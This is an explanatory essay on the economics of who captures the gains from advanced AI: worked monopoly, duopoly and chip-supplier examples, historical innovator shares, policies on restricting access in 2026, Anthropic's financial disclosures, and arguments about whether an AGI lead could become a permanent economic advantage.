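# Early access, wealth and the distribution of gains when a few actors control advanced AI

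## The question and the economic terms it uses

An organisation that controls the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems decides who may use them, when, and on what terms. It can use that control to get help from people, firms and states by offering them earlier access, money or ownership in return. The value of these offers depends on the older economic problem of how the gains from a new technology are divided among its owner, the businesses that use it, their workers and customers, and everyone else.

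### One developer and four firms

In a simplified case, four rival firms make the same product. Each sells a million units a year, a unit costs $100 to make, and competition keeps the price close to that cost. One developer owns an AI that can run production better, cutting the firms' own costs to $70 a unit. The computing power for the AI costs the developer another $5 a unit. Nobody else has a comparable system, and all four firms want it. The question is who ends up richer.

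The AI reduces the resources needed to make each unit from $100 to $75. If the firms together keep making four million units a year, it creates $100 million of value a year.

The terms of access determine who captures the $100 million. If the developer charges $30 a unit, the firms' total cost per unit returns to $100 and the developer keeps the whole gain. If it charges $5, just enough to pay for the computing, competition drives the price of the product down towards $75 and customers get nearly all of the gain. If it admits only one of the four firms at $5, that firm can sell at a little under $100, take business from its rivals and keep almost $25 on each unit.

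A developer that captures $100 million a year can pass the money on by paying its shareholders, raising its employees' wages, funding a public dividend or rewarding a politician's favourite region. Tax law and ownership partly determine who receives it, and the rest depends on choices and promises. If competition eliminates the developer's profits, a promise to share them is worth little.

How much value a developer tries to capture also affects how much is created. A developer that held out for $35 a unit would find no buyers, and the $100 million would never be created. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarising work by the economists Athey and Morton, make the general point that market structure affects both who captures AI's benefits and whether those benefits reach most of humanity.

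The single developer is a simplifying assumption. Several companies sell frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Even 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which ranks it among the world's most pressing problems, grants that continued commercial competition could give ordinary customers smarter and smarter models and even out differences between people.

### The terms

*Surplus* is a product's value to its buyer minus the cost of supplying it. An umbrella that costs $4 to supply and is worth $20 to a commuter in a downpour yields $16 of surplus. The price determines only how the buyer and seller divide that $16. For the four firms, the surplus is $25 a unit.

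Economists use *rent* to mean income above what a supplier needs to stay in business. It usually arises because rivals cannot enter the market. The only café beyond an airport's security gates, for example, can charge prices that would drive away its customers on an ordinary street. The developer's $100 million is not all rent, because the developer must also recover what it spent on research and training the model.

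A *complement* is something that a buyer must use together with a product to get any value from it. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) gives the example of mobile phones, which need cellular networks. AI needs chips, electricity and, in this case, factories. The owner of a scarce complement can claim part of the surplus. For example, if the only supplier of suitable chips raised its price so that computing cost $20 a unit, $15 of the developer's possible gain would go to the supplier.

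A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it refuses a deal. A job applicant with a second offer bargains harder than one without. The four firms can keep producing the old way at $100 a unit, so none will pay more than $30 a unit. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would improve their outside option. If it cut their costs to $90, they would pay the developer at most $20. Outside options can also get worse. Once three firms produce at $75, the fourth can no longer sell at $100, so it loses far more by staying out than it would have at the start.

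*Value-Based Business Strategy* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 1996) formalizes this bargaining. It defines a firm's "added value" as the part of the total value that would be lost without the firm. Under certain conditions, this is the most the firm can capture. If there is only one developer, its added value is the full $100 million. If there are two equally good developers, losing either one would not reduce the total, so each has an added value of zero. Neither then has a strong claim on the proceeds, even though the technology is as useful as before.

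*Early access* is use of a model before the public or competitors have it. *Exclusive access* is use of a model that others are not expected to receive at all. Both kinds of gap already exist between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases by four American companies between June 2018 and May 2026, records that the companies sometimes released new models late in those markets and sometimes not at all. Early and exclusive access can be hard to tell apart in advance, because a firm waiting for a later release cannot be sure that it will come.

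The *controlling developer* is the company or government that decides who may use the strongest AI systems. A *supporter* is a person, firm or state whose cooperation the developer wants and may pay for. *Benefit sharing* means giving others goods, money or access without a say in decisions, while *power sharing* means giving them a binding say over how AI is built or used. For example, a landlord shares a benefit by refunding a month's rent and shares power by giving tenants votes on the building's budget.

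Policy writers who discuss sharing the gains from AI mostly mean sharing material benefits rather than control. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish the sharing of resources, access and profits, none of which gives recipients a vote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they separate this claim from any right to a say in how the technology is governed. The distinction is less clear for a very large gift that the giver cannot take back, because such a gift also gives the recipient influence. For smaller gifts, the difference matters in practice because recipients who have a vote can use it to object if the gifts stop.

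### Cheap copies and scarce computing power

A trained model is a very large file of numbers that costs an enormous amount to produce but little to copy. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, describes this pattern for information in general, using encyclopedias as his example. Imitating the *Britannica* once required many scholars and a major publishing effort, but two decades later anyone could distribute a digital encyclopedia for next to nothing. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), calls software and knowledge of algorithms "non-rival" goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. When the developer turns away three of the four firms, it is choosing to withhold copies it could make.

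Computing power is different, because a chip that is busy with one firm's orders cannot handle another's at the same time. A developer short of chips therefore has to turn some customers away, although it still chooses which ones. This scarcity can explain a queue or a high price, but not a developer's refusal to let a firm with its own chips run a copy. Bostrom also observes that if every developer had the same algorithms, unequal access to computation and data would be the main difference left between them.

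Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two examples of the choice between sharing an invention and keeping it secret. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and children in difficult births. To protect their business, they kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under surgical drapes during deliveries. Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon who had independently invented a similar device, published his in 1723, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. Volvo shared Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt in 1959, filing an open patent that let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

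The best defence of withholding is that it pays for invention. Bostrom sets out the argument, which goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that monopoly profits reduce welfare in the short run but firms would invest less in research without the prospect of them. He adds that if openness slowed progress a great deal, the loss would plausibly dwarf the gain from cheap copies. However, inventors can still profit under openness. They have a head start while others learn to copy, and they may own a complement, an asset that the invention makes more valuable. For example, a mining company's new technique may open up its own ore deposits. The defence therefore supports some period of exclusive use, but gives little support for keeping an invention secret for a century.

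### Where the question came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term used for the strategic version of the question, *decisive strategic advantage*. He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this definition and narrows it to having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. The idea remains current in policy debate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses the expectation that sufficiently advanced AI will produce new weapons that provide such an advantage.

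Wealth alone would not meet Bostrom's definition. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of the concept. There, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources unpunished. He agreed that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could change this. His objection explains why payments to supporters matter, because a developer that is rich but vulnerable needs governments, suppliers and staff to let it keep its wealth.

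Economists had meanwhile been asking why inventors often fail to get rich. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 article, begins with the British company EMI, whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, a major advance in radiology. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Teece argues that when rivals can easily imitate a product, the profit goes to whoever holds the necessary complements, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. His 2018 article extends the point to general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which are used across the whole economy. He writes that their pioneers typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value.

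Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% across his calculations. He counted only profits above a normal return for the risk taken, so his measure is close to rent. The innovator's share starts at around 7% of the cost saving, and he assumed that it shrinks by about 20% a year as others imitate or improve on the idea. For the four firms, a 7% share would mean a first-year price of $76.75, which is the $75 cost plus 7% of the $25 saving. Customers would gain $23.25 a unit and the developer $1.75.

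These figures are averages for an economy in which imitators could usually enter, and Nordhaus notes that some industries, such as pharmaceuticals, keep much more. A controlling developer whose model nobody can copy or match would also keep far more than the average. The strategic and economic traditions disagree mainly about whether such a developer can exist for long.

The policy debate is the newest of the three sources. In 2026 the US government began to influence which customers received new frontier models first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a "quiet relocation" of the question of access from open politics to national security. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies advanced models before the public, may be among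 the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

### Commercial, safety and political reasons for restricting access

A developer may restrict access to earn more, either by charging a few customers a high price or by keeping the best model for its own products. It may also do so for safety, to keep a dangerous capability from attackers or to give defenders time to prepare. Bostrom adds another safety reason: a developer with a clear lead can pause to install safeguards, whereas one with close competitors may lose its place if it stops. Access may also be restricted for political reasons, to favor some groups or states over others, as when a government wants its own companies or allies served first.

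One decision in June 2026 shows how these reasons combine. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). There was a serious safety case for doing so. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had warned that its own Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, and the government was trying to keep such capabilities from criminals and hostile states, according to Fortune (2026). But the approved customers also gained a head start on their competitors, and officials gained the power to grant or refuse that advantage. OpenAI said that such a government process should not become the long-term default.

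When OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves who got early access, they often included major enterprise customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Government review can also favour large firms, even if its purpose is sincere. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the unpublished White House rules for reviewing models, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. By September, the White House wanted American reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. The reason quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "because they're American companies".

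Who gets access, and for how long, gives some evidence of why access was restricted. A restriction meant for safety should end once defenders have repaired the flaws, and should admit a small hospital as readily as a large bank if both are exposed. A commercial restriction should favor customers willing to pay more, and a political one should select by allegiance or nationality. The evidence is usually ambiguous, because banks and power companies are valuable customers and also run the systems that attackers most want to break into. The motive doesn't change what an excluded firm loses in the first month, but it may affect how long the firm stays excluded.

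## Who captures the gains when one or a few firms sell AI

In the earlier example, all four firms valued the AI at $30 a unit. In most markets, some buyers value a product more than others, and a seller without rivals has to choose between a high price and a large number of customers. Suppose demand for an AI service is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars at which buyers will take Q units. The keenest buyer would pay nearly $100 for a unit, the fortieth $60 and the eightieth $20. Each unit costs $20 in computing power to supply. The first 80 units are therefore worth supplying, at an average gain of $40 each, so the largest possible surplus is $3,200.

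### How market structure divides $3,200

When many sellers compete, buyers get all the gains. A seller who asked $25 would lose its customers to one who asked $24, and the price would keep falling until it reached $20, below which no one can sell at a profit. At that price, buyers buy 80 units and keep the full $3,200.

A single seller earns the most by charging $60. It sells 40 units at a margin of $40 and earns $1,600. To sell a forty-first unit, it would have to cut the price to $59 for everybody, which would earn it $39 on the extra sale but cost it $1 on each of the other 40. The buyers who pay $60 would have paid between $60 and $100, so they gain $20 on average, or $800 altogether. The remaining $800 is lost because the seller doesn't sell 40 further units that buyers value above the $20 cost but below the $60 price.

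With two sellers, the outcome depends on how they compete. In Cournot's model, each chooses how much to supply, taking the other's quantity as given. A seller does best by supplying half of the 80 profitable units that its rival doesn't supply. It supplies 40 if the rival supplies nothing, and 20 if the rival supplies 40. Both do their best only when each supplies about 26.7 units, which sets the price at about $46.67. The sellers then earn about $711 each, or $1,422 together, buyers also gain about $1,422, and $356 of possible gains is lost.

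If the two sellers instead compete on price, which economists call Bertrand competition, they undercut each other until the price falls to $20, and buyers again get all the gains. Undercutting is profitable only if a seller has the capacity to serve the customers it wins. A two-seller AI market therefore moves towards Cournot's result when chips are scarce and towards a price war when sellers have spare capacity.

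A seller that knew the most each buyer would pay could charge exactly that. It would supply all 80 units, waste nothing and take the full $3,200. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. No real seller knows that much, and customers who get a low price may resell to those facing a high one. AI developers can come closer than most sellers because they usually run the model on computers they control, can sell different tiers of service and can negotiate separately with large customers.

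Now suppose that the developer must buy its computing power from a chip supplier that also has no rivals. The $20 is now the supplier's cost, and the developer's best price is midway between what the supplier charges and $100. If the supplier charges $60, the developer sells at $80 to 20 buyers. The supplier earns $40 a unit, or $800, which is more than the $750 it would earn by charging either $50 (25 sales) or $70 (15 sales). The developer earns $20 a unit, or $400, and buyers gain $200. The other $1,800 is lost because each company adds its own markup without regard to the sales the other loses as a result.

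| Market | Price | Units | Developers | Chip supplier | Buyers | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sellers | $20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| One seller | $60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Two sellers (Cournot) | $46.67 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 0 | 1,422 | 356 |
| One seller, a separate price for each buyer | $20 to $100 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One developer behind one chip supplier | $80 | 20 | 400 | 800 | 200 | 1,800 |
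| Many developers behind one chip supplier | $60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

In the last row, competition among developers eliminates their profits, but buyers get only $800 because the chip supplier collects the whole monopoly profit. A merger between the supplier and a single developer would also lower the price from $80 to $60. Their joint profit would rise from $1,200 to $1,600, and buyers' gains would rise by $600.

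### Why past innovators kept so little

The historical evidence is much closer to the first row than the second. Nordhaus derived his 2.2% estimate from profits and productivity across the whole economy. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the method to major industries and again concluded that innovators capture only a minuscule fraction of the social return.

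The share is so small mainly because competitors imitate quickly. Suppose an invention saves $100 a year. On Nordhaus's figures, the innovator collects $7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. After twenty years it has collected about $35 of the $2,000 saved, or 1.7%. This calculation ignores discounting, so it only approximates his result. An innovator that started with half of the saving but faced the same imitation would collect about 12%. If its share also shrank by only 5% a year, it would collect about 32%.

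AI could depart from the historical average on both counts. Customers who rent a model over the internet never hold the file, so they can't take it apart as they could a scanner they had bought. Training a rival model is also far more expensive than copying most inventions, and a leading developer can use its own models to build the next ones.

Rivals nevertheless imitated the early leader quickly. The first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), from September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of the field. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4, and several of those models were free to download. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Its best model beat Google DeepMind's in only about 55% of users' side-by-side comparisons. Korinek and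 Vipra judged the market to be close to Bertrand competition, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models.

### Fixed costs and the number of sellers

A firm that charges only enough to cover its running costs has nothing left to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra distinguish the large fixed cost of training a general model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each use, and the low cost of answering each request. The training cost is the same whether the model serves a thousand customers or a billion, so the largest seller has the lowest average cost. The same model can also write code, check contracts and plan holidays, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

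In the worked example, suppose that a developer must spend $600 on training before it can sell anything. Two Cournot sellers would each earn $711 before that cost, so both can survive. A third would reduce earnings to $400 each, less than the training cost, so it stays out. If training rises to $1,000, even two sellers would lose money, so only one can remain and the market becomes a natural monopoly.

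Korinek and Vipra argue that AI is under growing pressure of this kind. They report that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. But better models also enlarge the market. If improvement raised the most any buyer would pay from $100 to $140, two sellers would earn $1,600 each and could again afford $1,000 of training. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. They also note that xAI, Elon Musk's company, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could still enter.

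One account of how concentration might arise draws on the internet platforms of the 2000s. Many companies entered, lost money for years and dropped out, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits. Four forces drove this "tipping" toward concentration: economies of scale, network effects (a service grows more useful as others join), user data that improved the product, and customers' reluctance to switch.

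The parallel with AI is only partial. Scale matters at least as much in AI, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people using ChatGPT. User data helps improve models, though it is not the main source of improvement, and Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can even favour laggards if additional data quickly loses its value. Users' reluctance to switch remains important. A better model also gives its owner an advantage in developing the next one. This effect is specific to AI and could keep a leader ahead even without the usual platform effects.

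Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production, could also concentrate the market. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models and puts them into Gmail and its office software. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra say this gave Microsoft the means to "strangle" OpenAI. An integrated company can deny rivals computing power, data or access to customers. But integration also removes the double markup, as the merger in the worked example did, so banning all such mergers could leave buyers paying more. Cases are harder to judge when the integrated company also supplies its competitors.

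The paper also argues that more competition is not always better. Developers racing for customers may cut corners on safety, and freely downloadable models help competition but could become too dangerous to release. If so, regulators might have to accept some monopoly profit in exchange for control.

### What a monopolist can charge the rest of the economy

Most businesses buy AI as an input. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a foreign monopolist that supplies it and charges each firm a fixed access fee plus a fee for each unit of use.

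A developer can capture more of the gains by charging both an access fee and a usage fee than by charging a usage fee alone. Suppose the demand in the worked example comes from ten identical firms. At $20 a unit, each would buy 8 units and gain $320. A developer could set the usage fee at $20 and charge each firm $320 for access, taking the entire $3,200 without having to tell buyers apart. Capping the usage fee at cost would not reduce this profit, because the developer would collect it through the access fee. If a regulator banned access fees instead, the developer would go back to charging $60 a unit. Athey and Scott Morton likewise conclude from their larger model that capping one fee shifts the rent into the other, so a regulator has to control both.

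In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms can enter and leave the market, so the developer's access fee reduces their number and leaves customers with fewer products to choose from. Each firm must cover both the access fee and a domestic licence fee out of its margin. If the two fees are equal, the same total spending supports only half as many firms. In the textbook case, an access fee does no damage because the number of buyers is fixed. The usage fee does separate damage by raising the cost of each unit.

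A developer can raise both fees until a firm would do equally well with its outside option, which is to return to its old methods while its rivals keep using AI. In the economic model, the monopolist typically charges up to that limit, as the developer in the first example did at $30, so businesses that adopt AI gain almost nothing from it.

The effect on the importing country comes down to three factors multiplied together:

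welfare with AI ÷ welfare without it = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (income with AI ÷ income without it)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the industry using AI, F is the licence fee, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Suppose for illustration that α is 0.5, σ is 5, φ equals F, unit costs fall by 20%, and payments abroad and lower wages reduce income by 5%. The factors are then about 1.118, 0.917 and 0.95. Their product is 0.974, so adopting AI leaves the country 2.6% worse off even though its firms become more productive.

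This result depends heavily on the assumption that the developer's profits leave the country permanently. Athey and Scott Morton say the assumption may also roughly describe a country whose own AI companies keep their profits within a narrow group. Where ownership is broad, much of the profit comes back as income, but the loss from higher prices and fewer products remains. Athey and Scott Morton also acknowledge that cutting monopoly profit too far could discourage investment in frontier AI.

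A monopoly at any one stage of the AI supply chain can raise prices for everyone downstream. Athey and Scott Morton list these stages as chips, models, business data and the channels through which software reaches customers, such as mobile operating systems. Agrawal and colleagues describe market power as a bottleneck, like the slow experiments and regulatory approvals that can delay the benefits of abundant machine intelligence. Open-weight models and fast followers can relieve a bottleneck in models, but they do little about one in chips.

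### Competition among the firms that use AI

The savings from cheaper AI reach final customers only if the businesses that buy it compete with one another. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models this competition among firms that differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI.

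Large, productive firms adopt AI first because they can spread the fixed cost over more sales. When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it produce more cheaply and gain market share, which raises concentration. Some smaller firms also find adoption worthwhile for the first time and win customers back. This second effect outweighs the first once adoption is common. In the model, calibrated to American data, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey put actual adoption at about 18% in the winter of 2025–26, so further adoption should reduce concentration if the model is right.

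Their evidence from job advertisements loosely fits this pattern. Between 2010 and 2018, the leading firm's share of sales grew by about 8 percentage points more in industries where the share of jobs requiring AI skills grew by one standard deviation more than average. Between 2019 and 2025, this relationship almost disappeared. These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and advertising for AI specialists is an imperfect measure of AI use. The turning point is also uncertain. The 15% figure depends on fitting the model to the Census number, but they also mention a survey of executives in which a much higher share of firms, about 70%, reported using AI.

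Falling concentration would not guarantee lower prices relative to costs. Industries that adopted more AI had larger increases in markups in both periods. In the model, the effect on markups depends on why adoption rises. When AI itself gets cheaper, firms that use it keep part of the saving as a wider margin, and the average markup keeps rising even as smaller firms catch up. When adoption gets easier for another reason, such as simpler installation, markups rise at first and later fall.

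The paper assumes that new AI sellers keep entering until their profits only just cover the cost of entry, so it cannot show what a developer that controlled the market would do. A developer that could keep rivals out and prices high would hold adoption down, and the paper's own mechanism implies that large incumbents would then keep more of their advantage. The same assumption affects the paper's policy result, that a subsidy of about 3% of AI-using firms' revenue would raise welfare by the equivalent of 0.35% of consumption. A monopolist already charging as much as its customers could pay might raise its price and collect the subsidy.

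### Who is keeping the surplus in late 2026

Anthropic's accounts, published in November 2026 before it sold shares to the public, give an unusually detailed view of one leading developer. Revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to preliminary figures in Fortune (2026), and reached $17 billion in the third (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Yet the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

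The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is weak evidence about the business of selling AI. The research firm Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Such charges typically grow when a company becomes more valuable, because its investors' claims are then worth more, so they point more to expected future profit than to present failure.

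Computing took the largest visible share of the revenue. Sacra calculates that revenue was 1.72 times spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, down from 2.08 times in the second. Such spending therefore rose from about 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. This spending also covers work other than serving customers, so the ratio is not a profit margin on sales. Anthropic blamed the ratio's decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. A developer that needs capacity immediately has poor alternatives, so it pays a premium, as one would expect from the chip-supplier example.

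The payments alone do not show how much suppliers keep as rent, because a data-centre owner has to spend part of what it receives on chips, buildings and electricity. The strongest evidence for rent at this stage is older and concerns chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. They also expected the high returns from scarcity to attract investment and new suppliers, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft were already designing their own chips.

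Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also connected to its competitors. The investment site inter.capital describes a contract for Anthropic to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, about 22% of its third-quarter revenue, to a company led by the founder of xAI. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and Google, which both invest in it. Having several suppliers improves Anthropic's bargaining position, but Amazon and Google can gain from its success both as sellers of computing and as shareholders.

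The accounts show what customers paid, but not their surplus, which depends on how much more they would have been willing to pay. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of revenue over the previous twelve months, an average of about $2.2 million each. Customers of that size have the money to test rival models and the ability to negotiate, which should protect some of their surplus. But a developer also has the most reason to work out individual prices for them.

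Open-weight models limit what any developer can charge. In the worked example, if anyone can run an open model for the same $20 but every buyer values it at $15 less than the leading model, the sole developer of the leading model can charge no more than $35. It sells 65 units and earns $975 instead of $1,600, while buyers gain about $2,110 instead of $800.

Some companies have good reason to supply such a model free. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its main income, as Korinek and Vipra point out. How much business an open model takes from the leading developer depends on what a failure costs the buyer. Suppose the leading model completes 90% of coding tasks at $10 an attempt, and an open one completes 70% at $1. Over 100 attempts, the leading model costs $900 more and avoids 20 failures, so it is worth the extra money only if each failure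 costs the buyer more than $45. A company repairing critical software would readily pay the difference, but one generating routine test code might not. The open model therefore takes away the leading developer's pricing power on routine work first.

When developers come under pressure, buyers do not necessarily get the whole gain. Open models also need chips, and if computing power remains scarce, its owners can raise their prices, as the supplier with many developers did in the table. A large seller of computing power, such as Amazon, can profit even from a model that anyone may download, if enough people run the model on its machines.

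This evidence suggests that developers are not yet keeping much rent and that the surplus is going mainly to customers and suppliers of computing, though nobody has measured the split well. But an operating loss is weak evidence of lasting competition. The monopolist in the example would report a loss of $400 if it spent $2,000 on training its next model, even while charging three times its running cost. Korinek and Vipra's tipping story also predicts years of losses before a few survivors raise their prices. A clearer sign of market power would be a developer whose prices stayed well above running costs after rivals had matched its older models.

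Anthropic's suppliers currently have a firmer claim on its future revenue than its shareholders do. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press. The amount due is slightly more than four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. If growth continues, these contracts may secure capacity that a new entrant cannot get. But Anthropic will still owe its suppliers if growth stalls, and its shareholders will get only what is left.

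## When an early lead becomes permanent

A developer with no rivals this year may have several next year, as OpenAI did after it released GPT-4. This kind of temporary lead is a *first-mover advantage*. Some researchers think a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly all the tasks people can, could instead keep growing until nobody could catch up.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, names and defines this possibility. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead in AI reinforces itself, the gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends on the direction of the gap, not its size. A country 10% richer than its rival may have a decisive advantage if the ratio is rising and the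 rival cannot reverse it, whereas a country ten times richer has only a first-mover advantage if the ratio is falling.

Economic advantage also differs from military dominance, which was Bostrom's concern when he wrote of a decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma does not assume that the richer side could force the poorer one to obey. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce, however small its economy. But great wealth might eventually buy the means to overcome this deterrent. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from a research group that studies rapid AI progress, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

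### Davidson's growth argument

Davidson had earlier argued in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country might get this far ahead without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and tentative.

Ordinary economic growth has recently doubled national economies about every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at 3% a year, American output will still be eight times as large a century later.

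AGI could change this because it would let an economy produce its own workers. A country today can build more factories, but it can't manufacture people to staff them. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend part of its output on more labour, which would increase output and pay for still more labour. Davidson argues that this loop, together with existing feedback loops, would make the growth rate itself rise over time. He initially assumes that all countries follow the same growth path and exchange neither goods nor ideas. Under these assumptions, a larger economy is further along the path, so it grows faster than a smaller one.

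He illustrates this with a simple growth rule:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Suppose an economy's growth rate at any moment is proportional to its current size. Two countries start at sizes 1 and 0.5, growing at 5% and 2.5% a year. After 10 years their sizes are 2 and about 0.67, so the leader is three times as large. After 18 years their sizes are 10 and about 0.91, and the 2-to-1 lead has become 11-to-1. The leader is then growing at a rate of 50% a year and the follower at about 4.5%.

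However, the follower always stays 20 years behind the leader, reaching size 1 at t = 20 and size 10 at t = 38. The gap in output widens because 20 years of growth multiply output by more when growth is faster. Davidson gives a similar example in which the leader starts 50% larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If economies eventually double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as the follower.

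The rule can't hold forever, since it would give the leader infinite output at t = 20. Growth would slow at some physical limit, and the follower would then begin to close the gap. The argument therefore works only if growth becomes very fast before it slows, with output doubling every couple of years. Davidson acknowledges that most economists expect no significant acceleration. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, they mostly expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best.

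*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) offers some evidence that much faster growth is physically possible. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines. He found that physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly, because few autonomous robots exist and the tools for making them are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

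This supports only part of Davidson's argument. Binder keeps production methods fixed at those of 2017, so his automated economy grows quickly but at a steady rate. If two countries grew this way, a two-year head start would give the leader four times the follower's output, and the ratio would stay at four. For the ratio to keep rising, technology would have to improve as production expanded. Binder expects that it would, but his calculation leaves this out.

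### Trade, missing suppliers and copying

Countries that trade heavily with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow on its own, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. A country with less than half would also struggle to bargain for a larger share, because the others could outgrow it if they failed to reach a deal.

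He nevertheless thinks that the United States or China could come to produce more than half of world output by leading in AI. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. An eightfold rise in output relative to the rest of the world would take the United States from a quarter of the total to about 73%, or China from a fifth to two thirds. Britain's rise is weak support for this, since it took four centuries, started from a tiny share and ended far short of half.

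A group of allies could outproduce the rest of the world more easily than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50% of world output. They would lose that majority if any one of them left, and countries might hesitate to join for fear that the bloc would split after winning.

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on foreign suppliers. Chipmaking is the clearest case, because its essential steps are spread across many countries. Without foreign trade, the United States would have to rediscover the methods of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that a leader could survive the loss of trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had more than half of the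 total would still have more than half. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead. He argues that once economies double every year or faster, a short period of slower growth is worth accepting for lasting dominance.

His example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose instead that the leader starts with 60% of world output, and that its output falls to a third of its former level while the rest of the world's falls only to half. Both sides then produce the same amount, so the leader has lost its majority. The reply works only if the leader is no more dependent on the others than they are on it.

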